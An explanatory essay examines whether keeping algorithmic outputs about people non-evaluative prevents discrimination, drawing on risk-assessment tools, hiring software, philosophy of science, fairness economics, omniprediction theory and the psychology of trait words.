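# Does Keeping AI Outputs Non-Evaluative Prevent Discriminatory Use?

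## What is a non-evaluative output, and what is it supposed to prevent?

A non-evaluative output is a statement a computer system produces about a person that neither rates them as better or worse nor recommends an action. It may report how they answered a questionnaire, how strongly they show a personality trait, or how likely they are to miss a court date. Employers, courts and websites use such systems, which range from simple points tables to machine learning models. Their makers often present the lack of a verdict as a protection against discrimination, reasoning that a system that doesn't judge people cannot make prejudiced judgements, and that the decision is left to a human who knows the rest of the case.

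### From a description to a decision

Suppose a hospital needs someone to file records alone at night in a basement archive. Marta applies and fills out a personality questionnaire. An AI system processes her answers and produces a report for a recruiter. The report could stop at any of several points before a hiring decision.

| Step | What the recruiter has | What somebody had to add |
|---|---|---|
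| Description in words | "Agrees with most statements about enjoying company" | A choice of questions |
| Trait score | "Extraversion: 78 out of 100" | A rule for which answers count, and a scale |
| Flag | "Risk of leaving within a year: yes" | A link between the trait and this job, and a cut-off, here 70 |
| Recommendation | "Do not invite to interview" | A view that the risk outweighs whatever else Marta offers |
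| Decision | A rejection email, ready to send | The recruiter's agreement |

A description is an output about what a person is like or is likely to do, with nothing about whether that is good or what anyone should do. Scores and flags are compressed descriptions. A score is a number for a probability or the degree of a trait. A trait score measures a lasting personal characteristic, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. A flag is a yes-or-no mark for whether a feature or risk is present, with no action attached. An evaluative output is a rating of the person as better or worse, or a statement of what should be done about them. The plainest kind is a recommendation, which names the action to take.

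The recommendation is the first openly evaluative output. The recruiter could accept everything in the report before it and still invite Marta, perhaps because the last three clerks were quiet and all left anyway. With the same 78, she might be well suited to the reception desk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", a rule about what should be done given what is likely, and notes that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, gives a clearer example from medicine, in which a system classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. Doctor and patient may fully believe the output and still have to choose between removing the mole, watching it and leaving it alone.

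Evaluation may already have entered unnoticed when people decided that extraversion was worth measuring and chose the words to describe people. Philosophers call words such as "reliable" and "aggressive" thick terms because they seem to describe and evaluate at once.

When the report only flags applicants, the cut-off of 70 separates two labels. Once a recommendation depends on the flag, applicants who score 69 and 71 are treated differently, and 70 becomes a threshold, meaning the score at which a person's treatment changes. Something similar happened in Kentucky courts, which Albright studied. Before June 2011, judges setting bail there already received a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, without any advice. That month, under a new policy, they began receiving advice not to require money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The calculation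 behind the prediction did not change, but the line between moderate and high risk now determined what advice a judge received.

The developer builds the system, the user acts on its output, and the subject is the person the output is about. Marta is the subject, and the hospital, through its recruiter, is the user. The user can be more than one person, as is usually the case in the courts.

### What counts as discrimination

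Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. Kelly Trindel, writing on hiring tests, lists the characteristics protected in US employment: race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information. The recruiter would discriminate directly by turning Marta down because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The hospital would discriminate indirectly, even without intending to, if it rejected everyone who scored above 70 on extraversion, more women than men scored above 70, and extraversion had no bearing on how well people file records. US law calls direct discrimination disparate treatment and indirect discrimination disparate impact.

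*Griggs v. Duke Power*, the landmark case on disparate impact, involved test scores. Trindel recounts that after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Duke Power company of North Carolina began to require a high school diploma and minimum scores on two written tests, one of mechanical comprehension and one of cognitive ability, in every department except the worst-paid. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company, which had not shown that the requirements had much to do with doing the jobs well. A score on a cognitive test is a trait score in the sense used here. It does not include a hiring recommendation, and Duke Power itself chose the minimum score that ruled people out.

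### The assumption in the developers' own words

The most carefully worded example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that a philanthropic foundation developed in 2013 for American courts to use between arrest and trial. APPR, the initiative that now helps courts use it, describes the steps in *How the PSA Works*, and they are much like Marta's. The tool assigns points for nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and past failures to appear. The points are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a "violence flag" for a new violent arrest, which is either present or absent. A separate document, the Release Conditions Matrix, then matches the scores to conditions of release. Each local court system, not the developer, must write its own matrix before it starts using the tool. So APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*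 can state that the tool "does not recommend release, conditions of release, or detention", and that the judge always makes the final decision.

That is accurate for the PSA itself, but the judge may still receive a recommendation. It comes from a committee of local officials rather than the developer, and the committee has already done much of the evaluating.

The developer has also tried to take evaluation out of the presentation. Early versions of the scheme paired each combination of scores and charges with a recommended decision. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Arnold Ventures and APPR ask courts to drop that framework, to keep any recommendation of detention out of the matrix, and to avoid coloring its cells orange or red, since such colors "can needlessly raise concerns among decision makers". APPR also prefers to speak of the likelihood of success, to avoid reinforcing an assumption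 that people will fail. These precautions are sensible. The advice about colors also suggests that the developer doesn't think leaving out the recommendation is enough by itself to keep the output from swaying a judge.

COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for people in the correctional system, is older and better known. Its developer, Northpointe, wrote in a field guide that the tool provides "decision-support information" and that the company supports using professional judgement alongside it.

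PwC's *Personality Questionnaire*, a page for applicants to the accounting firm, says that there are "no right or wrong answers" and that the answers will help the firm "evaluate how your personality aligns with our values and culture". These statements are compatible, because an applicant can describe themselves accurately and still be rejected for the answer. The questionnaire produces a description of the applicant, which the firm then evaluates.

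Four job applicants have sued the software company Workday, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, age, disability and gender. Workday's *Trust by Design*, a statement from January 2026, calls the allegations false and stresses that its AI "does not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. A spokesperson repeated the point in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, adding that the technology looks at qualifications and not at protected traits. Developers tend to offer these two separate reassurances together, that the AI doesn't make the decision and that it doesn't consider protected traits.

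Some developers go beyond description. *Talent Insights*, a product of the hiring-software firm Sapia.ai, scores each competency from 1 to 5, ranks every candidate against the others, lists strengths and "risk factors", and suggests questions for the next interview. Sapia.ai advertises that it "tells you what to do next", which here means asking more questions, a much milder step than rejecting a candidate. But a ranking of candidates is evaluative even when it is expressed as a number, so a buyer can't tell from the format alone whether the software's output is evaluative.

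Image describers differ from the other cases here because their makers mostly leave out identity. Since 2016, Facebook has automatically generated alt text, the picture descriptions that screen readers speak aloud for blind people. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the company's policy from its public statements. Facebook started with the 200 concepts that its annotators found most often in a sample of photos and removed 103 of them, including words for gender, adjectives that depend on context, such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that an algorithm finds hard to learn. The system had to be about 80% confident before it used any of the remaining words, and as much as 98% confident for a few sensitive ones. Facebook set these limits partly for fear of wrong or offensive tags. According to its *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions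 for People Who Are Blind* (2021), every description also opens with the hedge "May be".

Google took the same approach in 2020, when its image-labelling service stopped returning "man" and "woman" and began returning "person". Its reason, quoted by Hanley and colleagues, was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The American Anthropological Association gives human writers similar advice in its guidelines. For someone whose identity the writer doesn't know, it suggests "a light-skinned person with short black hair", to inform the reader without assuming anything.

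"Woman" is not a verdict, so leaving it out is different from leaving out a verdict. The hope is similar, though, that readers who are told only what anyone can see will have less basis for prejudice. Hanley and colleagues noticed that "beard" and "jewelry" stayed on Facebook's list. Either can serve as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it.

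Non-evaluative outputs can also leave out information that users want. Blind users told researchers that they wanted to know the gender, race and looks of people in pictures on social networks. An artist's 2017 exhibition showed how Facebook's system had described famous photographs. It described a photograph of John F. Kennedy riding through Dallas moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car."

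### Three claims

The assumption behind these cases is that keeping outputs non-evaluative prevents discriminatory use. It consists of three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the other two.

1. An output about a person can be free of evaluation.
2. Such an output leads to less discrimination than an evaluative one.
3. Responsibility for the evaluation then rests with the user.

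Zeiser considers evaluation-free outputs as a design strategy, in which the system presupposes no value-judgements and leaves all of them to the human. He lists risk scores and psychological profiles of applicants among the descriptive outputs that might fit this strategy, but raises doubts about whether even these are as neutral as they look. An experiment on recruiters would not settle that question, because the answer depends on the wording of the output and the choices behind it, such as what to measure and which errors to tolerate.

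We need experiments and records of real decisions to tell whether descriptions lead to less discrimination, and much depends on choosing the right comparison. Albright distinguishes four settings: a person decides with no algorithm, a person sees a prediction, a person sees a prediction and a recommendation, or a rule decides alone. Studying judges before and after they receive a tool doesn't isolate the difference between describing and recommending. That requires showing some users only the description and others the same description with a recommendation, then comparing the gap between groups of subjects as well as the average decision. Adding a recommendation could increase or reduce discrimination. A biased recommendation might sway a fair-minded recruiter. Or a recruiter who dislikes talkative women might use Marta's 78 against her, when a recommendation from a sound rule would have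 restrained that dislike.

The description may also reach other users. A manager could use Marta's score to find her a place in a busy team, and another employer could use it to screen out people like her. This is dual use, the capacity of one tool or finding to serve both acceptable and harmful purposes. Leaving out the verdict doesn't determine which purpose the score will serve.

Legal responsibility, meaning whom a court will hold liable, can differ from moral responsibility, meaning who ought to answer for the judgement. The hospital might be fully liable for rejecting Marta and still have a fair complaint against the developer who sold it the questionnaire. With the PSA, it is also unclear which user to hold responsible, the officials who wrote the matrix or the judge who followed it.

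## What is the best argument for leaving evaluation to the user?

The best argument is that different users may have good reasons to act differently on the same description, and a developer who adds a verdict will then get it wrong for some of them. Philosophers of science developed this argument about scientists in the 1950s, and economists and computer scientists have since expressed it mathematically.

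### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that value judgments are part of the procedures of science. Many philosophers of the time accepted that values influence which problems a scientist picks, but not that they belong in the procedures themselves. Rudner's argument was that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. For example, we would want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

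Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. It applies to the flag on Marta's report. Whoever set the cut-off at 70 had to decide how many false alarms to tolerate for each real leaver, even though the flag, "Risk of leaving within a year: yes", contains no verdict on her.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are instead of accepting them. In his example, tests on a sample of polio vaccine give some probability that the whole batch is free from active virus. That probability might be high enough for a veterinarian who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist declares the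 batch safe or unsafe, one of the two gets the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist gives them both the probability, each can decide based on how bad each kind of mistake would be in their own case.

Jeffrey allowed one alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each user. His argument therefore counts against a single verdict for everybody, but not against a developer who learns what a particular hospital cares about and writes a recommendation for it.

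### One score, two correct decisions

Suppose two hospitals offer training places, and a system predicts the probability p that an applicant will complete the course. The first hospital is short of staff, so it values a place at +3 if the applicant completes the course and -1 if they don't, with rejecting the applicant counted as 0. The expected value of an offer is 3p - (1 - p), or 4p - 1, which is at least 0 when p is at least 0.25. The second hospital weighs the two outcomes equally, at +1 and -1. Its expected value is p - (1 - p), or 2p - 1, so it needs p to be at least 0.5. In general, if completion is worth b and dropping out is worth -c, the threshold for p is c / (b + c).

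Marta scores 0.4, so both hospitals put her chance of finishing at 40%. An offer to her is worth +0.6 to the first hospital and -0.2 to the second, so the first should accept her and the second should reject her.

If the developer had sent only an "unlikely to complete" flag for everyone below 0.5, the first hospital could not tell Marta from an applicant who scored 0.1. It would have to accept both or refuse both, and either choice would be wrong for one of them.

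### Whether the probability is itself free of values

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties "may be fatal" to it. He also admitted that his view of science looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

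Jeffrey's answer works better for private belief than for published output. A person can think rain fairly likely without deciding that 0.6 is the correct figure, but a developer has to decide that a model is good enough to sell. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele revived Rudner's conclusion for government advisers, based partly on this difference between private and public decisions and partly on the form in which advisers must report. The form matters in the Public Safety Assessment, for instance, where somebody had to choose which defendants would get a 3 and which a 4.

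The best-known modern critic of Jeffrey's view is Douglas, who argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists risk harmful error well before they state a conclusion, when they choose methods and sort borderline evidence. A developer who predicts whether clerks will leave must decide whether a transfer to another ward counts as leaving, and what to do with missing records. Each choice makes some errors more likely and others less likely, and the finished score doesn't show which.

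Gregor Betz defended a later version of Jeffrey's position in 2013. He argued that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by hedging their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. A developer might report only that between 20% and 60% of past applicants like Marta completed the course. If the records are good, the developer can say this without weighing the consequences of a mistake. But careful hedging can also make an output less useful. The range here includes both hospitals' thresholds, so neither would know what to do.

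Justin Biddle took the opposite side in 2020 and applied inductive risk to tools such as COMPAS, which estimate whether a person will reoffend. He argued that building such a tool involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do, and that the consequences can fall unequally on different groups. A developer who reduces the number of dangerous people rated low-risk will usually rate more harmless people high-risk.

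These objections refute the claim that a score contains no value judgements, but they weaken Jeffrey's practical point less. The developer who reports 0.4 has made several judgements but has not decided how much a dropout matters compared with a completed course, which is the judgement on which the two hospitals differ.

### Fairness as a matter of thresholds

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) extends this argument from good decisions in general to discrimination. It argues that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction but not the prediction itself, so the many developers who hide race from an algorithm to make it fair are making a mistake. Someone who wants more disadvantaged students at a college should make the most accurate forecast possible and then set a different admission threshold for those students.

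*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same four researchers, gives a fuller proof. It models a planner who has a limited number of places and gives extra weight to the outcomes of a disadvantaged group. The planner multiplies each person's predicted outcome by their group's weight and admits those with the highest scores. Suppose the weight is 1.25 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else. A disadvantaged applicant with a prediction of 0.44 then scores 0.55 and ranks above an applicant from outside the group with a prediction of 0.52. If the threshold for everyone else is 0.5, the threshold for the disadvantaged group is 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4.

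The planner's concern for equity changes only the threshold, a result Rambachan and colleagues call "equity irrelevance". Distorting the predictions would throw away information, including which disadvantaged applicants would do best. The result holds even for biased training data, provided that the data carry some signal and the planner corrects for what they believe about the bias.

For the 2018 paper, the researchers took a nationally representative sample of American teenagers, predicted their college grades from high school information, and simulated admissions. Three of them later reported the results with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They compared an algorithm that could see race, one that could not, and one that first adjusted the high school data so that Black and white students had the same averages. To make the comparison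 fair, they held constant the share of admitted students with a college grade average below 2.75. With that share at 14%, the class looked like this:

| Algorithm | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Cannot see race | 7% |
| Adjusts the data to equalise averages | 11% |
| Can see race | 19% |

Data on race or sex can help an algorithm because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of managers who rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest mark. An algorithm without data on sex treats all the ratings as accurate and underestimates the women, while one with that data learns to ignore the women's ratings.

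The college result comes from a simulation with no admissions officers, so it shows what a well-meaning planner could achieve with a good prediction. The size of the effect may also depend on the data. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, Sanchez (2025) concluded that leaving race out of such models introduces no notable bias and may even improve fairness. Sanchez wrote for ACT, which sells the admissions test whose scores did well in the study. Both findings could be true, since Sanchez compared measures of fairness in the predictions and the economists counted who would be admitted.

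The law is a bigger obstacle. Pauline Kim reports in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that there is broad agreement that hiding race or sex from a model will not prevent discriminatory effects and makes bias harder to detect. There is dispute over how far US law lets anyone use race to correct the problem. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. Many employers therefore may not lawfully follow the economists' approach of pursuing fairness by adjusting the threshold for each group.

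### Omnipredictors

Jeffrey's scientist and the economists' planner both start from good probabilities, but real systems produce estimates, and a developer normally trains a model to minimise one particular loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each combination of action and outcome. The first hospital assigns a penalty of 3 to refusing someone who would have completed the course and 1 to accepting someone who drops out. A model trained on those penalties may be a poor guide for the second hospital. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best straight line for separating two kinds of case tilts as the relative penalty for the two errors changes, and recalibrating the scores afterwards does not fix this.

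They asked whether a developer could train one predictor before knowing anybody's costs. An omnipredictor is a predictor that users can adapt afterwards to many loss functions. Take a family L of loss functions, a class C of rules that choose an action from a person's features, and a small allowance δ. A predictor f, which gives each person x a number between 0 and 1, is an (L, C, δ)-omnipredictor if for every loss function ℓ in L there is a function k such that

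E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ

Here y is the outcome, for instance 1 if the person completes the course and 0 if not, and E is the average over the population. For any user whose costs are in the family, there is a rule k for turning the score into an action that will cost at most δ more, on average, than the best rule in C for those costs. For the first hospital, k is "offer a place at 0.25 or above". Since k needs only the individual's score, the user can apply it without retraining the model, an advantage that *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) points out.

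True probabilities would meet this definition with δ equal to 0, but nobody can learn them in general. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a weaker property, multicalibration, is enough to produce omnipredictors for a broad family of convex loss functions, including those that put any fixed weights on the two kinds of error. A score is calibrated if it matches observed rates, so that about 40% of the people who score 0.4 complete the course. It is multicalibrated, roughly, if this also holds within a large collection of overlapping subgroups, such as women, people under 30, and women under 30. Computer scientists invented multicalibration to protect such groups from unfair predictions.

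In rough outline, the proof puts everyone with the same score in one bin. Multicalibration means no rule in C has more than a tiny correlation, inside the bin, with who completes the course. So a rule that treats people in the bin differently gains almost nothing over treating them all alike. The best single action for all of them depends only on the share who will complete the course, which is the score.

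The allowance δ for each hospital is 2αB, where α measures the departure from perfect multicalibration and B is the larger of the hospital's losses from the two types of error. If α is 0.01, the first hospital could lose up to 0.06 more per applicant than it would with the best rule in C, and the second up to 0.02 more.

The guarantee also covers subgroups, but it weakens as they get smaller. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the allowance can be 40 times as large if the rules in C give outputs between 0 and 1. For the first hospital, that makes the allowance 2.4, while the loss from the worst possible error is 3. The score may still work well for such a group, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for it unless α is much smaller.

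An omnipredictor is guaranteed to do well only in comparison with the rules in C, so it can be useless if those rules are all poor. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three yes-or-no features in which the outcome is positive when an even number of them are "yes". No weighted sum of the features correlates with the outcome, so a predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. Decisions based on that score are wrong half the time. The simple rule "predict a positive outcome if at least two features are yes" is wrong only a quarter of the time, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because it isn't a weighted sum.

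Developers may be able to get some of these benefits without building a new predictor. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers how to correct an existing predictor's scores for all decision tasks at once. For corrections that never reverse the order of two scores, an algorithm from 1955 already does this by merging neighbouring scores whenever the higher one has the lower success rate.

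This strongly supports Jeffrey's division of labour, because a developer can serve users well without knowing their values. But the guarantee also holds for users with bad values. Gopalan and colleagues note that a user may want different loss functions for different subgroups, for example when age groups react differently to a medical treatment. A recruiter who minds a failed hire more when the hire is a woman could also use two loss functions, and the same predictor would help him minimise both.

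### What the arguments need in order to prevent discrimination

All of these arguments depend on predicting the right outcome. The two hospitals can share a forecast of whether Marta will complete the course, but it is little use to a third hospital that cares whether she will be good at the job. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume agreement on which outcome to predict, and they cite a health care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health.

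The score also has to be comparably accurate across groups. Suppose that 40% of the men who score 0.4 complete the course, but 60% of the women with that score do. The second hospital, with its threshold of 0.5, will turn away women whom it would accept by its own standards, even though it has no prejudice against them and has set its threshold correctly. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023) examined two models, one that predicts course completion and one that predicts degree completion. Bias in either could similarly lead American community colleges to give less help to at-risk Black students than to white students at lower risk of failing. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* points out that the harm depends on the use, and that in admissions, a prediction that reflects the lower success of earlier minority students could lead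 a college to reject an applicant.

If evaluation is left to the user, the user has to be informed. Jeffrey wrote of supplying probabilities to "rational agents", who know how bad each mistake would be for them and can work out a threshold. A recruiter who has never considered how bad a dropout would be has no particular reason to choose 0.25, 0.5 or any other threshold. Too little information can also increase discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* cites studies suggesting that when US policies stopped employers from asking about criminal records, employers became less willing to hire Black applicants, apparently because they used race as a substitute.

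Finally, the user must not want to discriminate, or somebody must be able to stop them. Rambachan and colleagues also model a market in which some firms are prejudiced. Without algorithms, each extra fact that the regulator lets firms consider improves their predictions but also gives prejudiced firms another excuse for rejecting people. With algorithms, Rambachan and colleagues would let firms use any characteristic that helps to predict the outcome, if the firms disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then make prejudiced and unprejudiced firms with the same prediction function follow the same rule. Discrimination falls to zero in the model, which assumes that people with the same observed characteristics have the same average outcomes regardless of their group.

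That remedy depends on inspecting the evaluation as well as the prediction. A recruiter who looks at Marta's 0.4 and decides in private has no written decision rule to disclose.

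## Can a description of a person be free of evaluation?

Some descriptions of a person can be nearly free of evaluation, but the ones that recruiters and courts find most convenient usually aren't. Marta's 0.4 is a number for a named outcome, completing the course. Reports about people also contain words such as "conscientious", "aggressive" and "high risk", and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether such words can describe a person without judging them.

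### Taking the judgement out of a word

Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate and do little else. A recruiter who hears that Marta did something bad in her last job doesn't learn what she did. If told that it was selfish, the recruiter knows that she put herself before others in some way, and probably thinks less of her too. Bernard Williams, who named terms like "selfish" thick in 1985, held that they are both guided by the world and action-guiding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. The facts determine whether "selfish" applies, and if it does, people often have a reason to act on it.

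Williams and Hilary Putnam denied that thick terms such as "selfish" can be separated into a description and a judgement. If they could be, a developer could keep the description and drop the judgement. Philosophers on their side often cite John McDowell's argument about an outsider who tries to learn a community's word for a virtue without sharing its conception of that virtue. The same argument can be made about "lewd" and an outsider who cannot share the community's attitudes to sex, even in imagination. The outsider could memorise everything the community has called lewd so far, but would not know how to apply the word to new cases, because the old ones may have nothing in common except that the community objects to them. If the description were separable from the judgement, the outsider should be able to learn it alone and use the word correctly.

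R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn thought that a word's descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. Blackburn added that we need to separate them to criticise how people use such words. He argued that men who call grown women "cute" are admiring an infantile and unthreatening appearance, and that to object to this we have to be able to pick out the appearance without admiring it.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, take the same side but accept that the outsider would fail. On their analysis, calling an act courageous means roughly that it is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The word has distinct parts, but applying it requires a view on which goals are worth the danger. So even if thick terms are separable, a developer who deletes the praise from "courageous" may be left with a description that still requires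 value judgements.

Pekka Väyrynen takes a third position, that the evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning. Listeners assume it because most people who use the word share the attitude, much as they assume other things speakers leave in the background. This explains why someone can call a woman chaste while leaving open whether chastity is good. It also fits cases where the evaluation is reversed, such as Blackburn's example in which "frugal", normally a compliment, is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality.

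Väyrynen's view is the most encouraging for developers, since it implies that the right context could make a thick term neutral. A simple disclaimer may not be enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people find it odd to call an act selfish and then deny any suggestion that it was bad. People who object to a word such as "chaste" also avoid it in questions and denials, apparently because those uses convey the evaluation too. A form that reads "Aggressive: no" therefore still presents aggression as a fault.

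Willemsen and Reuter's *Separability and the Effect of Valence* reported the first experiment on whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of thick terms can be separated in ordinary language. Their later surveys suggest that speakers can cancel the praise in "friendly" or "courageous" more easily than the criticism in "rude" or "selfish". If so, disclaimers are less effective for critical words, which are the most likely to lose someone a job.

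### "Aggressive", "conscientious" and "high risk"

"Aggressive" fits the view of Williams and Putnam best. Shouting at a colleague, driving close behind another car and bidding high for a rival company don't look alike, and a person who saw nothing wrong with any of them would struggle to guess what else counts as aggressive. If the word's description can't be separated from its evaluation, a system can learn to apply it only from people who share the relevant attitudes. On Elstein and Hurka's approach, a developer could specify the general type of behaviour, perhaps pushing for what one wants against resistance, but somebody would still have to decide how much pushing is too much. For Väyrynen the word could be neutral, and in an advertisement for an "aggressive" salesperson it is praise. But a recruiter who reads it in a report on a filing clerk will probably assume it expresses disapproval,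 as it usually does.

A conscientiousness score is different because it follows a rule. The system adds up the answers to certain questions, and an outsider who saw no value in tidiness or hard work could do the same sum. But the recruiter sees the name "conscientious" and not the questions, and so takes the score as a compliment. Williams and Putnam could object that the ordinary word means more than any sum of answers. Someone who thinks the description can be separated from the evaluation could report the answers instead. Väyrynen's view allows that the same score might count against an applicant for a job that needs improvisation.

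"High risk" also sounds like a judgement, because we speak of risk only when somebody wants to avoid the outcome. We don't say that someone has a high risk of promotion, for example. Some philosophers do count risk as a thick concept. But "high risk" is the easiest of the three to separate into description and evaluation, because the developer defined it as a probability above a cut-off. Even if Williams and Putnam are right about ordinary language, the developer can state the outcome, the probability and the cut-off separately. Changing "risk of failure" to "likelihood of success", as APPR prefers, doesn't remove the evaluation, because "success" is just as evaluative as "failure".

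### Choosing what to mention

A report without thick terms can still be slanted. In his 1980 essay "Description as Choice", the economist Amartya Sen argued that describing something means selecting, from all the true statements about it, those that are relevant to some purpose, so truth alone doesn't make a description good. Suppose one report says that Marta left her last job after four months, and a fuller one adds that the clinic where she worked closed. Both are accurate and contain no verdict, but only the first is likely to count against her.

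Developers make the same kind of selection when they choose what to measure and which data to use, and Zeiser argues that they cannot do this in a value-neutral way. Selection isn't necessarily unfair, and a recruiter who knows what the report covers can ask about the rest. But the recruiter can't find out what is missing just by checking each sentence for accuracy.

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova identified a related problem in a 2018 article on the science of well-being. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "People with long commutes have lower well-being" is such a claim. Researchers can test it with data, but only after deciding what it means for a life to go well. Predictions about employees are often mixed too. "Applicants like Marta perform poorly in solitary jobs" depends on what counts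 as performing poorly, which could mean filing slowly, making mistakes or displeasing the manager.

Alexandrova would let scientists keep making mixed claims, but she asks them to state the values those claims presuppose, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those affected. In 2022 she and Mark Fabian argued that measures of thick concepts call for "coproduction", in which researchers develop the measure together with the people it concerns. The developer of a hiring tool could follow this advice by telling the hospital that "performance" means the manager's yearly rating, and by asking clerks whether that rating is a fair measure of their work. The prediction would still rest on a value judgement, but the hospital could see that judgement and reject it.

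### How psychologists tried to separate the two

Psychologists approached the problem through ratings. In 1967 Dean Peabody pointed out that the usual opposites confuse two differences. "Generous" and "stingy" differ in how freely a person spends and also in how favourable they are, so someone who rates a neighbour as generous may mean that he gives a lot away or just that he is nice. Peabody's solution was to assemble sets of four words:

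| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little | Thrifty | Stingy |
| Spends freely | Generous | Extravagant |

Peabody then told people one trait of an imaginary person and asked them to infer others, using scales where one end matched the given trait in behaviour and the other matched it in merit. For example, people might judge whether a thrifty man was more likely to be stingy, which describes similar behaviour but is unfavourable, or generous, which is favourable but describes contrasting behaviour. Across many such sets, people's inferences mostly followed the behaviour, and Peabody concluded that the descriptive side of trait words matters more. Other psychologists, including Rosenberg and Olshan in 1970, replied that his analysis had understated a strong evaluative dimension.

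The descriptive and evaluative parts can also be calculated separately from ratings on the four words. Suppose one colleague rates Marta 6 out of 7 for thrifty, 5 for stingy, 3 for generous and 2 for extravagant. The descriptive score is the two "spends little" ratings minus the other two, (6 + 5) - (3 + 2), or 6. The evaluative score is the two favourable ratings minus the two unfavourable ones, (6 + 3) - (5 + 2), or 2. A second colleague rates her 5, 6, 2 and 3 on the same words, which gives the same descriptive score of 6 but an evaluative score of -2. The colleagues agree about how Marta handles money but not about whether to admire it.

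This only works when the language has all four words. "Cruel" cannot be balanced this way, because it is hard to think of a favourable word for someone who enjoys making others suffer.

In 1994 Gerard Saucier studied how to separate description from evaluation in the overall structure of personality ratings. In models of this kind, each rating reflects a particular trait plus a general tendency to answer favourably or unfavourably. That tendency causes problems for questionnaires on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). The five are independent in theory, but people who score well on one tend to score well on the rest. In 2009 Martin Bäckström and two colleagues found that almost all of this overlap in three questionnaires came from a single factor related to social desirability, the wish to give answers that look good.

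Their remedy was to reword the questions. "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone". The first change makes a virtue less attractive, and the second makes a fault less embarrassing. *Social desirability in personality inventories* (2013) reports that undergraduates neutralised items by following written instructions, so psychometric expertise isn't necessary, but it also warns that the method is "no miracle cure".

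Neutral wording reduced the evaluation but didn't eliminate it. Fifty Swedish students rated the desirability of the statements from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral, and the average was 6.55 for a standard questionnaire and 5.67 for the reworded one. The overlap between traits also shrank. When the researchers made neutral items evaluative again, the general factor came back, which is good evidence that the wording had caused it.

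Neutral wording also made the scores more specific. Among 249 online participants, agreeableness correlated with life satisfaction at 0.43 on a standard questionnaire but only 0.11 on the neutral one. Part of the apparent link between kindness and happiness probably came from a habit of giving favourable answers to both sets of questions. Emotional stability remained strongly related to life satisfaction, at 0.63.

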